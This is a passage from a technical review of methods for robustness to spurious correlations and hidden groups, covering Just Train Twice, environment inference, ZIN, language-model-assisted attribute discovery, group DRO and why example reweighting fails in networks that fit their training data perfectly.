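1. Train a classifier by ERM, and stop early so that it does not memorise the training data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. These are the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second classifier by ERM on the new training set.

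The training data need no group labels, but the designer needs a small group-labelled validation set to choose λ and the stopping point.

For the bird photographs, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. About half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the correlation holds. The researchers suggest that the first model got these wrong because fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds at all. Leaving them out of the error set still lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%, so accuracy depends mostly on how often each group appears in the error set. UV-DRO is similar in that the elicited answers need the right frequencies but can be wrong about individuals.

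The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction.

| Method in Liu and colleagues | Birds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Joint DRO (CVaR) | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, labelled groups | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

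Across four datasets, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. One of the four is CivilComments, where balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO, so success there is little evidence that the method found hidden groups. On the other three, the average was 68%. Average accuracy fell, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

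Joint DRO also gives more weight to examples with high losses, but it keeps changing which ones. At some points in training on the birds, its worst fraction contained only about 20% of the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference by updating their own error set during the second training run. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes through the data, 72.1% with one every 20, and 88.6% with one every 50. Frequent updates seem to lower accuracy, though the researchers tested this on only one dataset.

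The method fails if the first model's mistakes do not reveal the group. If every waterbird in the training data is on water, for example, relying on the background causes no mistakes. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) lists this need for counterexamples among the method's limitations. The first model can also make too few mistakes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) left Just Train Twice out of its test on CivilComments because the language model BERT had an error rate of only about 3%, too low for the method to converge. In the same paper, BERT trained on MultiNLI with Just Train Twice had 75.4% accuracy on a second dataset of sentence pairs, compared with 80.1% for ERM.

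In the heart-disease example, the errors show which patients are ill, not which ones smoke. ERM predicts a risk below 50% for everyone, so it classifies every patient as healthy, and the error set contains all the ill patients and nobody else. Counting each ill patient λ times raises the predicted risk for everyone. At λ = 6.2, the predicted risk is 36.5% for patients who are not obese, which is right for the clinic, but 63% for obese patients, almost twice the true figure of 32.5%.

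### Inferring environments and clusters

Invariant learning looks for features that have the same relation to the label in several environments, such as different hospitals. It normally requires data that record the environment of each example. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer the environments from an ERM model $\Phi$ instead. They keep the model fixed and give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, with two environments in all. They then choose the probabilities that make the model look least consistent across environments, by maximising the size of

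$$\nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{at } w = 1.$$

This gradient is zero if rescaling the model's outputs would not reduce the loss in that environment. A large gradient means the same output corresponds to different label frequencies in different environments. An invariant learner or group DRO then trains a new model on the inferred environments.

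If the first model relies only on the spurious feature, the best split separates examples where that feature agrees with the label from examples where it does not. On the bird photographs, one inferred environment contained mostly birds on their usual backgrounds and the other mostly birds on unusual ones. If the first model uses a mixture of features, the split is not guaranteed to be useful.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) clusters the training examples by the features an ERM model has learned, then runs group DRO over the clusters. This improved worst-case performance over ERM on four datasets. However, the clusters have no names, so a designer cannot easily check what they represent. A group can also form a cluster only if the model's features distinguish it from others.

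Both methods now serve mainly as baselines. Ghosal and Li (2023) later compared them in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, where environment inference reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on the bird dataset and 83.3% on CelebA. Just Train Twice did better on the bird dataset and slightly worse on CelebA, and newer methods that use a few group labels beat both methods.

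### Two explanations for the same data

These methods work only if the first model relies on something spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that any method with only features and labels needs some assumption of this kind. In their example, a model predicts a label from the shape and colour of a handwritten 0 or 1. The training data mix two environments in equal parts, with no record of which environment each example came from.

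| Features that agree with the label | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Shape may agree with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A model should then rely on shape, because the link with colour may change again. Alternatively, colour may agree 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, in which case a model should rely on colour. Both explanations give the same averages, 75% for shape and 85% for colour, and the same table (for instance, the share of examples where both agree with the label is 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375). More data would make the shares in the table more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

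Lin and colleagues generalise the example to any case where the spurious features are related to the label. Another process could then have produced the same data with a different set of stable features, including some that were spurious under the original process.

They also built both versions of the digit data and tested models on data where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

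| Method in Lin and colleagues | Environments recorded? | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant learning | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so the first model relies on it, and environment inference then treats it as spurious. This works if shape is the stable feature but fails badly if colour is. Hedging between the two cases would not help much, because even a classifier designed for these two test sets could guarantee only about 55% accuracy on both.

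Such methods can still work on a particular dataset despite the theorem. In the bird photographs, for example, the background is the feature to ignore. But good results there are evidence that the assumption suits that dataset, and a designer with new data has to justify the assumption again.

### What extra information must provide

The obstacle disappears if each training example comes with a suitable extra variable $Z$, such as its date or location. Lin and colleagues require two things of it. First, once the stable features $X_v$ are known, no way of splitting the data by $Z$ may add information about the label:

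$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every split } \rho,$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. Otherwise the method would discard stable features. Second, for every spurious feature, some split by $Z$ must reveal a change in its relation to the label. Otherwise that feature would look stable. Under some further assumptions, their method finds the right features if both conditions hold, and can fail if either does not. A split that depends on the label in a one-to-one way breaks the first condition, as does one that treats every example separately, as environment inference does.

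Their method learns the split and the model together. It penalises the model by how much each environment's loss would fall if that environment had its own classifier, and searches for the split that maximises this penalty.

One test involved identifying land cover from satellite data, with training locations outside Africa and test locations inside it. Accuracy was 58.3% for ERM, 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate as $Z$. The researchers say climate did worse than location because it helps to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition. Environment inference scored 64.8% without any extra variable, so its assumption may have held here. Another test involved recognising smiles in CelebA, where smiling was correlated with gender. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% both for ERM and with one other facial attribute in $Z$, and rose to 67.3% as the number of attributes increased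 to seven. Invariant learning with the true gender labels reached 75.0%.

Lin and colleagues mention human annotations of unmeasured variables as a possible $Z$. The answers that Srivastava and colleagues collected would probably not qualify, because the workers saw the label before writing them. Smoking status would not qualify either, since smoking affects heart disease directly. The two methods need different information because they have different aims. ZIN looks for features whose relation to the label is stable, and the heart-disease data contain none. UV-DRO keeps the unstable feature and limits the harm from relying on it, which requires a variable that adds information about the label.

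Surner and colleagues use another kind of extra information: pairs of examples that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as the same digit in two colours or the same face edited to change its gender. Each training step first adjusts the model to treat both examples in a pair alike. It then updates the model on the ordinary task, but by less if too many pairs still receive inconsistent predictions. The pairs make up about 3% of the training data, and the method works even when the rest contains no counterexamples to the spurious correlation. However, someone must already know which attribute to vary.

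### Asking a model to name the spurious attribute

Language models can suggest such attributes. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used them this way for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. The descriptions often list attributes of the category, such as wheels for a mountain bike, but some attributes, such as trees, belong to the surroundings. The researchers checked the lists for four datasets by hand and found that fewer than 7% of the attributes were spurious. Removing them raised accuracy on new categories from 65.3% to 67.7% for one existing method and from 66.1% to 67.7% for another.

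Their automatic version, SAP (spurious attribute probing), has three steps. First, GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, lists the attributes in training images of a category and classifies each as part of the object or not. The researchers then fit a linear classifier that recognises categories from how well each image matches each attribute. Finally, they label an attribute as spurious if it is not part of the object but has a higher weight in this classifier than the lowest-weighted attribute that is part of the object. For laptops, SAP found the spurious attributes "mouse", "coffee", "charger" and "worktable".

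To make a model rely less on these attributes, Tian and colleagues generate images of each one and train the model to tell these images apart from the real category. Worst-group accuracy was 89.7% on the birds and 87.4% on CelebA, compared with 65.9% and 28.3% for a linear classifier trained on the model's image features. Averaged over three methods and 11 datasets, accuracy on new categories was 76.4% with images of spurious attributes and 73.5% with the same number of generated images of the categories themselves, so the benefit seems to come from what the generated images show.

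The paper also compares SAP with human supervision. The researchers removed the spurious attributes of one category at a time, using either SAP's list or a manual one, and measured accuracy on four altered versions of the ImageNet photo collection. They report that SAP's list did as well as the manual one or better, but show the results only in a chart. The researchers wrote the manual list themselves after looking at five images per category and consulting Wikipedia and ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show how SAP would do against crowdworkers or against people without a language model.

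### Checking whether a classifier uses the pattern

An attribute can be correlated with the label without affecting a model's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, tests for this in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks the programs. The system keeps a pattern only if its association with a label holds in two separate parts of the data.

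The next step is a causal check, in which a language model edits each text as little as possible to remove the pattern while keeping the text's meaning. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly, the system counts the pattern as one the classifier was using. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

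The system selected ten patterns in MultiNLI. BERT used nine, but RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, used only six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of the associated label by 10. Film reviews served as a control, because words such as "excellent" are correlated with a positive label for legitimate reasons. The check could test 13 patterns in the reviews and correctly classed none of them as exploited.

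On CivilComments, the programs then provided the group labels for retraining the classifier's last layer on balanced groups. The table gives BERT's results with different ways of finding the patterns.

| Source of groups in Ravuru and Srivastava | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 59.0 |
| Word statistics | 64.8 |
| Language model's suggestions, unchecked | 65.1 |
| Word statistics with the same statistical filter | 68.2 |
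| UNMASK without the causal check on single patterns | 70.7 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 |

An earlier paper reported 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. UNMASK's patterns recovered six of the eight demographic identities in the dataset, missing "male" and "female". Most of the gain came from the suggestions and the statistical filter. The stricter causal check removed one pattern and added 1.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. It is therefore more useful for diagnosing a model than for improving its accuracy. UNMASK's advantage also depended on the retraining method. With a method that trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, groups from plain word statistics gave 69.3% and UNMASK's groups gave 66.0%.

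The causal evidence also has limits. An edit can change other properties of a text, and when several patterns occur together, the system removes them all, so the measured drop may overstate each pattern's effect.

### Variables missing from the input

SAP needs an attribute that appears in the image, and UNMASK needs one that a program can detect in the text. To suggest a variable missing from the data, such as smoking, a language model has to use general knowledge about the people the data describe, as the crowdworkers did.

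*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers gave language models key information from four published observational studies. The models suggested unmeasured confounders and judged how robust each finding was, using the E-value. This is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden variable would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away their association. For an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it equals

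$$RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

The studies did not record the suggested confounders, so their data cannot show whether any of them mattered. A stronger test would be to hide a recorded variable, ask a language model what is missing, and compare its suggestion with the hidden values.

A high E-value is also weak evidence that a predictive model will still perform well after a shift. In the heart-disease example, obesity has a risk ratio of 2.5 in the training data, which gives an E-value of 4.4, but the association reverses in the clinic.

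Training also requires a value of the missing variable for every example. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* gets values like these from a language model, but no published study appears to have trained a DRO method on values supplied this way and tested it on a real shift.

### When group membership is uncertain

Even a visible attribute can be ambiguous. Some of the bird photographs have both land and water in the background, and a classifier that labels backgrounds automatically will sometimes be wrong. PG-DRO, the method of Ghosal and Li, replaces each group label with a probability. They first train a classifier on a small set of examples with known backgrounds, then use it to estimate the probability $Q_{ig}$ that training example $i$ belongs to group $g$. The objective is

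$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}.$$

A landbird whose background is water with probability 0.6 contributes 60% of its loss to the group of landbirds on water and 40% to the group of landbirds on land. The term with $C$ puts more emphasis on small groups, which a model is more likely to overfit. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method is ordinary group DRO with this size adjustment.

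Ghosal and Li compared probabilities with hard labels from the same background classifier, across two image datasets and five ways of obtaining the labels. Probabilities improved worst-group accuracy by 1 to 3 points in nine of the ten comparisons and matched hard labels in the other. With group labels for only 988 CelebA images, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4%, compared with 88.7% for group DRO with labels for all 182,637 training and validation images. The difference is smaller than group DRO's standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the main benefit is that the method needs far fewer labels. It also worked when the background classifier had no group labels, reaching 89.4% on the birds and 88.8% on CelebA, but the designer still had to know which attribute to look for.

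The groups in these experiments combine the attribute with the label, as in "waterbird on land". This makes sense when the image determines the label, but it would be harmful in the heart-disease example. If the model predicts a risk of $q$ for patients who are not obese, every ill patient has a squared loss of $(1-q)^2$ and every healthy one a loss of $q^2$, whether or not they smoke. The worst-group loss is then smallest at $q = 50\%$, even if the designer knows who smokes. UV-DRO defines groups by smoking, without the label, and predicts 40%.

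### Topics and people in language-model training

A language model may be used on a different mixture of topics from the one it was trained on. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Yonatan Oren and colleagues used a topic model to sort the training text into topics, then trained the language model to minimise its loss on the worst mixture of topics that overlapped enough with the training data. All text on a topic gets the same weight, so the worst case cannot be a collection of odd sentences from many topics. Some topics are harder to predict than others, so the researchers subtracted a baseline for each topic's difficulty before comparing losses.

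Even when the domains are known, differences in their difficulty can make DRO focus on the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate three experts, plain DRO on the raw losses eventually devoted all the training to code, although instruction following had fallen furthest below its own best level. They redefined the worst domain as the one with the largest such fall, and also made the method less sensitive to noise. The revised method beat plain DRO on five of six benchmarks. The new definition may not be the main reason, because removing it changed no score by more than about one point.

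The groups can also consist of people. Developers often train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and a model that fits the average choice favours the majority. If the groups are known, group DRO carries over directly. The survey *RLHF* (2025) gives the objective for one such method:

$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_g w_g\, \mathbb{E}_{D_g}\big[\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

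Here $D_g$ contains the choices of group $g$, the loss is high when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, and the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The last term keeps the trained model $\pi_\theta$ close to the original, $\pi_0$.

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, can infer the groups. It fits a separate preference model for each group, moves each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats the two steps. It then trains the language model to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group.

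This requires several choices from each person. Suppose everyone compares one long answer with one short one, and half choose the short one. Everyone may be indifferent, or half may always want short answers and the other half long ones. The data are the same either way, as in the digit example. Repeated choices separate the two explanations, because people with firm preferences choose consistently. If one group picks the short answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, a single choice identifies a person's group correctly 80% of the time, and the majority of five choices does so 94% of the time.

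Small groups are harder to serve even after the method finds them, because each group's preference model learns only from that group's choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the least satisfied group is a minority. Its alternative uses everyone's choices to learn the traits that groups share. In the paper's experiments, this raised the win rate by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

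## Why reweighting fails in neural networks that fit the training data perfectly

Most methods that infer hidden groups end by giving some training examples more weight than others. In a large neural network, these example weights may have almost no effect on the final model, even if every group is correct. Group DRO shows this most clearly because its training data come with group labels, so wrongly inferred groups cannot be the cause.

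### The group DRO algorithm

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average training loss on group $g$. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Sagawa and colleagues alternate between two updates. They raise the weights of groups with high losses, then take a gradient step on the weighted loss:

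$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\nu L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\nu L_k(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

The step sizes $\nu$ and $\eta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches of examples.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and $\nu$ is 0.5. The update multiplies their weights by $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.649$, then divides by the total to give new weights of 0.40 and 0.60. The gradient step uses $0.40\,\nabla L_1 + 0.60\,\nabla L_2$. If the groups contain 90 and 10 examples, each example in the smaller group now counts about 13 times as much as one in the larger. If the losses didn't change, the smaller group would have 98% of the weight after ten updates. But if both losses reached zero, both factors would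 be 1 and the gradients would vanish, so neither the weights nor the model would change further.

An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. Their gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. For convex losses, they prove that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

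A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and theory for the non-convex case has advanced slowly. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for a single neuron when the groups are known and some labels may be arbitrarily wrong. The algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best neuron's worst-group loss, provided the inputs in every group are well spread out.

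Fixed weights would be simpler. For a convex loss, some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem first. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. In a simplified version of Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample, model A has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, model B has losses of 1 and 0, and model C has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO selects C. Minimising a loss with fixed group weights never does, because one group has at most half the weight, so either A or B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less.

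### Regularisation and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both standard networks at the time. When trained with the usual settings until the loss stopped falling, both ERM and group DRO models classified at least 99% of every training group correctly. On CelebA, however, both had a worst-group test accuracy of only 41.1%. The researchers repeated the experiments with two kinds of regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They first strengthened the penalty on large parameters, by a factor of 10,000 for the birds and 1,000 for CelebA. Separately, they used early stopping, which ended training after a small number of passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

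| Training in Sagawa and colleagues | Birds, ERM | Birds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse on both image datasets. A model that cannot fit all the training data must make errors, and ERM makes them mostly in the smallest groups. With early stopping, ERM correctly classified only 14.2% of the training examples in the worst CelebA group, compared with 85.1% for group DRO. Average test accuracy was slightly lower for group DRO (91.8%) than for ERM (94.6%).

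The paper concludes that group DRO brings no improvement with the usual settings. That fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points better than ERM. The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where results were similar or worse.

Even a regularised model may do much worse on a small group in testing than in training. With the strong penalty, this gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group of birds and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore introduced the size adjustment that PG-DRO also uses, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group of $n_g$ examples. At $C = 2$, the best value for the birds, it adds 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group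 accuracy by only about a percentage point.

They also compared group DRO with training on equal numbers of examples from each group, after tuning the regularisation for both. Equal sampling came within 3.4 points of group DRO on the bird dataset and 5.6 on CelebA. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). So changing the group weights during training can make a large difference, but only if the model does not fit the training data perfectly.

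### Why the weights stop mattering

The developers of DORO later gave a theoretical explanation. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, define generalised reweighting as any method that takes each gradient step on a weighted training loss,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

with weights that sum to 1 and may change at every step $t$. ERM and other methods with fixed weights are examples, and so are most forms of DRO. (*Contextures* (2025) uses the same definition.) Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all these methods end at the same model if they reach zero training error from the same starting point.

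The proof is short for a linear model, $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, with the squared loss. Assume that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as training examples. Each gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)} \big(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\big)\, x_i.$$

Whatever the weights are, the step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The total movement from the starting point is therefore also such a sum, $\sum_j a_j x_j$. If training starts at zero, fitting every label requires

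$$\sum_j (x_i \cdot x_j)\, a_j = y_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

These $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns have exactly one solution because the inputs are linearly independent. The example weights affect the path and speed of training, but a method that fits all the labels must end at that solution. A different starting point changes the right-hand sides of the equations, but the same argument applies.

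For example, suppose two training inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 1 and 0. If the parameters start at zero, every reweighting that fits both labels ends at $\theta = (2/3, -1/3, 1/3)$. The parameters (1, 0, 0) also fit both labels, and would be the right answer if only the first feature mattered. No reweighting can reach them, because that would require moving in the direction (1, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to both inputs.

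Zhai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and a single 1. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters in three ways: with ERM, with the two digits weighted equally, and with group DRO. All three training losses went to zero, and the three sets of parameters converged to the same point. The experiment confirms the algebra but is too small to show how far the result applies to practical networks.

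The extension to neural networks relies on the fact that, in a very wide network, each parameter barely moves during training. The network then behaves almost like a linear model whose features are its gradients at the start:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta^{(0)}) + \big(\theta - \theta^{(0)}\big) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta^{(0)}).$$

The predictions of the reweighted network and ERM differ by at most of the order of $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the layers, so halving this bound requires a network 16 times as wide. The bound requires the network to be fully connected, with a smooth activation function and output weights that start at zero. The gradients at the training examples must be linearly independent, the learning rate must be small, and training must run long enough to converge. The example weights must also settle at positive values, as they did for group DRO in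 the six-image experiment.

Practical networks meet few of these conditions. They are not infinitely wide, and much of their success comes from learning new features, which the linear approximation rules out. This may be why group DRO still beat ERM on the bird dataset with the usual settings.

Classification needs a separate argument because the logistic loss never reaches zero. The parameters of a linear classifier keep growing, and only their direction converges. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for any example weights that converge to positive values, this direction maximises the smallest margin, $y_i\,(\theta \cdot x_i)$ with labels of 1 and −1. The margin measures how far an example is on the correct side of the boundary. If two examples have perpendicular inputs of equal length and one has ten times the weight of the other, its margin is larger by only about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, because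 the logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. Both margins grow without limit, so this fixed difference eventually becomes negligible.

### Preventing a perfect fit

The theorem does not rule out that reweighting could work with sufficiently strong regularisation. In the six-image experiment, with a weak penalty on the distance from the starting parameters, all three methods still fit the labels and converged to the same parameters. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed. Zhai and colleagues also prove that, for wide networks and the squared loss, if a regularised model's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

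The corresponding guarantee for classification is much weaker. It covers only test points whose margin under the maximum-margin classifier exceeds a threshold, and reducing the training loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers that threshold by only about a third. Training accuracy can stay high even when the loss is well above zero. With the strong penalty, group DRO still classified 99.1% of the training birds correctly, but it did far better than ERM on the worst group. Training loss is therefore a better guide than training accuracy to whether the weights still matter.

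Early stopping works because reweighting changes the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 and the common from the rare digits by step 150, but it did not separate the two rare digits until step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70.

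One study uses a simplified model in which the network can place each training example anywhere in its internal representation. The time needed to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to the strength of that distinction in the table of training labels. If common classes are $R$ times as large as rare ones, telling two rare classes apart takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long as telling two common classes apart, or 3.2 times as long for $R = 10$. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two times equal. The weights don't change the final model, so they help only if training stops before the model reaches that point. The study concerns classes of different sizes, not hidden groups within a class, but the same reasoning would explain why group DRO did well on CelebA with early stopping and no better than ERM without it.

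### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the relevant one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks by ERM on the bird photographs and then tested them on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even for a network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks could recognise birds well, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

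Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep every layer of the ERM network except the last, which they replace with a logistic regression fitted to a small dataset with equal-sized groups. They build this dataset from the validation examples, keeping all of the smallest group and a random sample of each of the others. They average the results over ten such samples and use a penalty that favours using few features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on the birds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. The results on the birds and CelebA are close to those for group DRO, although this method needs group labels only for the validation data.

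Discarding examples can succeed where reweighting fails because it changes the set of inputs that determines the solution. In the three-feature problem, giving the second training example a weight of one millionth would eventually lead to the same parameters as before, whereas removing it would lead to (1/2, 0, 1/2).

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining had seemed to work even without balanced groups. They found no strong evidence for their first explanation, that ERM gives all the training examples of a class nearly the same internal representation and retraining on new examples corrects this. No such collapse was clearly present in training runs of normal length on any of four datasets. They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately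 for the original training and the retraining. Retraining generally improved on ERM only if its data were better balanced than the original training data. Its worst-group accuracy also closely tracked that of ERM trained from the start with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on the birds dataset and CivilComments. Last-layer retraining is therefore a way to use group information with little computation, but it still needs that information.

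Weights can work again in the last layer, because it has far fewer parameters than the whole network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the best weight for a rare class when the last layer has $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples, and $\delta = d/n$ is below 1. They assume that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and use the squared loss. If the rare class has a share $\pi$ of the data and $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$ is the usual weight, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

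$$r + (r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

For a class with a 20% share, the usual weight is 4, but with five examples per feature the best weight is 7. The formula holds only when $\delta$, the number of features per example, is below $2\pi$, twice the class's share. Above that limit, no weight is large enough to equalise the error rates. For a class with a 1% share, the formula requires more than 50 examples per feature, so weights can fail for small groups long before the model has enough parameters to fit every example.

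Retraining the last layer also cannot supply features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make a network trained on ordinary photographs classify objects by shape instead of texture. Retraining its last layer on images without the original textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, the method can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

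### Changing the loss

The weights lose their effect in classification because the logistic loss falls so fast. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls more slowly for correctly classified examples, in proportion to a power of the margin such as $1/m$. In the example of two perpendicular inputs, a tenfold weight then makes the margin about 2.2 times as large, and this ratio persists however long training runs. The weights therefore affect the final direction even though the model classifies every training example correctly.

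Another approach builds the larger margin into the loss. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) multiplies the model's outputs by a different factor for each class or group during training. A linear model then reaches the same loss only if examples from small classes lie further from the boundary. Adding a constant to the outputs changes the course of training but not its end point, for the same reason that reweighting fails to change the end point.

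A penalty on the internal representation can also remain active after the training loss reaches zero. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compute the average representation of each group. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a spurious direction, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a useful one. Their method adds two terms to the worst-group loss that discourage the classifier from using the spurious direction and encourage it to use the useful one. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 90.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison. On CelebA, the method tied with the best at 91.4%. The improvement is small, and the method needs a group label for every training example.

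*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) moves part of the training to validation data. The last layer is fitted by group DRO on the training set. The other layers, and a parameter that limits how unequal the group weights can be, are trained to minimise the worst group's loss on the validation set. Learning can therefore continue after the network fits the training set perfectly, although a large network could in principle overfit the validation set too. In another version, a second model predicts the groups of training examples that lack group labels. It learns whatever grouping helps on the validation set, so its predictions need not be accurate, but the validation examples must still have group labels.

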